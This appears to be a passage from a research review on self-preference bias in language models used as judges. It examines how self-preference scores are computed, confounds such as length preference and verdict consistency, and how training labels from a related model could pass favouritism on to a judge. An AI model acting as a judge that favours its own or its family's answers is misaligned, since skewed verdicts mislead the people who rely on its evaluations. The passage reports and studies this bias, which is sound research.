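Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 had the most negative score, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured itself in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, so a result for one model may not hold for its successors.

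The baseline formula doesn't remove a judge's general preferences for length and style, although Yang, Hu and colleagues say it does. The formula designates one answer in each outside pair as the target and counts how often the judge picks it in both orders. Either answer can be the target, so when the judge is consistent, the target wins half the time. The baseline is therefore about half the judge's consistency on outside pairs, whichever kinds of answer the judge prefers.

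A judge that always picks the longer answer, and always writes the longest one, chooses itself on every pair. With a baseline of 0.5, its self-preference score is +0.5, although authorship plays no part in its choices. LongCat's high score could mean that it favours its own writing as such, or that its answers have a quality it favours in any model's answers.

The self-preference score also depends on how often the judge flips. Kimi-K2-Thinking's baseline implies that it was consistent on only about 22% of outside pairs, so its score could hardly have been lower. Suppose a judge picks itself in 70% of its consistent verdicts. If order-swap training raised its consistency from 50% to 90%, its score would rise from 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10 to 0.63 − 0.45 = 0.18, even if that 70% share stayed the same.

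### Soumik's model-origin pairs

Soumik tried to measure self-preference alongside position, length and style. In each of the first 50 pairs, one answer was by Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other by Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o and Llama had written none of these answers, so the pairs could not be used to test whether either model favoured itself. Gemini's answer was also always in the first slot.

Soumik therefore added 100 pairs, 25 for each combination of GPT-4o or Llama with Gemini or Claude, and randomised the order. On the original pairs, judges' preferences varied and did not consistently favour their own model family. The scores for the new pairs appear only in the paper's released data. Even with those scores, a preference could reflect a better answer, because each model wrote its answer independently. With 25 pairs per combination, the standard error can be as large as 0.2 on a scale from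 −1 to +1, so only strong preferences would be detectable.

### What order-swap training can teach

Order-swap training does not directly discourage self-preference, because favouritism, like length bias, depends on the answer itself rather than its position. Rewarding correct verdicts does discourage it, but only if the training pairs include the judge's own wrong answers and the labels are independent of the judge's preferences.

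Labels from a related model could teach a judge self-preference. Suppose a teacher model labels pairs of equally good answers, one from its own family and one from another, and favours its family 70% of the time. A developer then adds a swapped copy of each pair. Over the whole set, the first slot wins half the time, so position doesn't help predict the label, but choosing the teacher's family still matches the label 70% of the time in both orders.

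A student that learned to pick the favoured family's answer would earn 0.7 per verdict under an ordinary correctness reward, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Under J1's reward for being right in both orders, it would still earn 0.7, but guessing would earn only 0.25. The student would then learn the teacher's favouritism as a stable preference, which is self-preference if the student comes from the same family.

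The risk of self-preference depends on where the labels come from. JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's judgements, which would include any favouritism GPT-4 had towards its own family of models. ConsistRM uses the judge's own votes as labels, which could reinforce a preference it already has. J4R's labels for maths and logic answers don't depend on anyone's taste, and PA-GRPO's labels at least come from human voters rather than language models.

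This route is an inference from how the training works. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies a judge's post-training data as one influence on its self-preference, which fits the inference but doesn't show that the preference came from the labels.

The self-preference studies above don't settle what order-swap training does, because they test general-purpose models rather than judges trained with J1, J4R or PA-GRPO. Researchers could use Roytburg and colleagues' substitution to compare a judge before and after such training. They could give both versions the same wrong answers, some from the judge's base model, some from the model that labelled its training data and some from unrelated models, and measure each version's content term for each source. If training had passed on the labelling model's preferences, the judge's tolerance would have increased more for that model's mistakes than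 for the others'.
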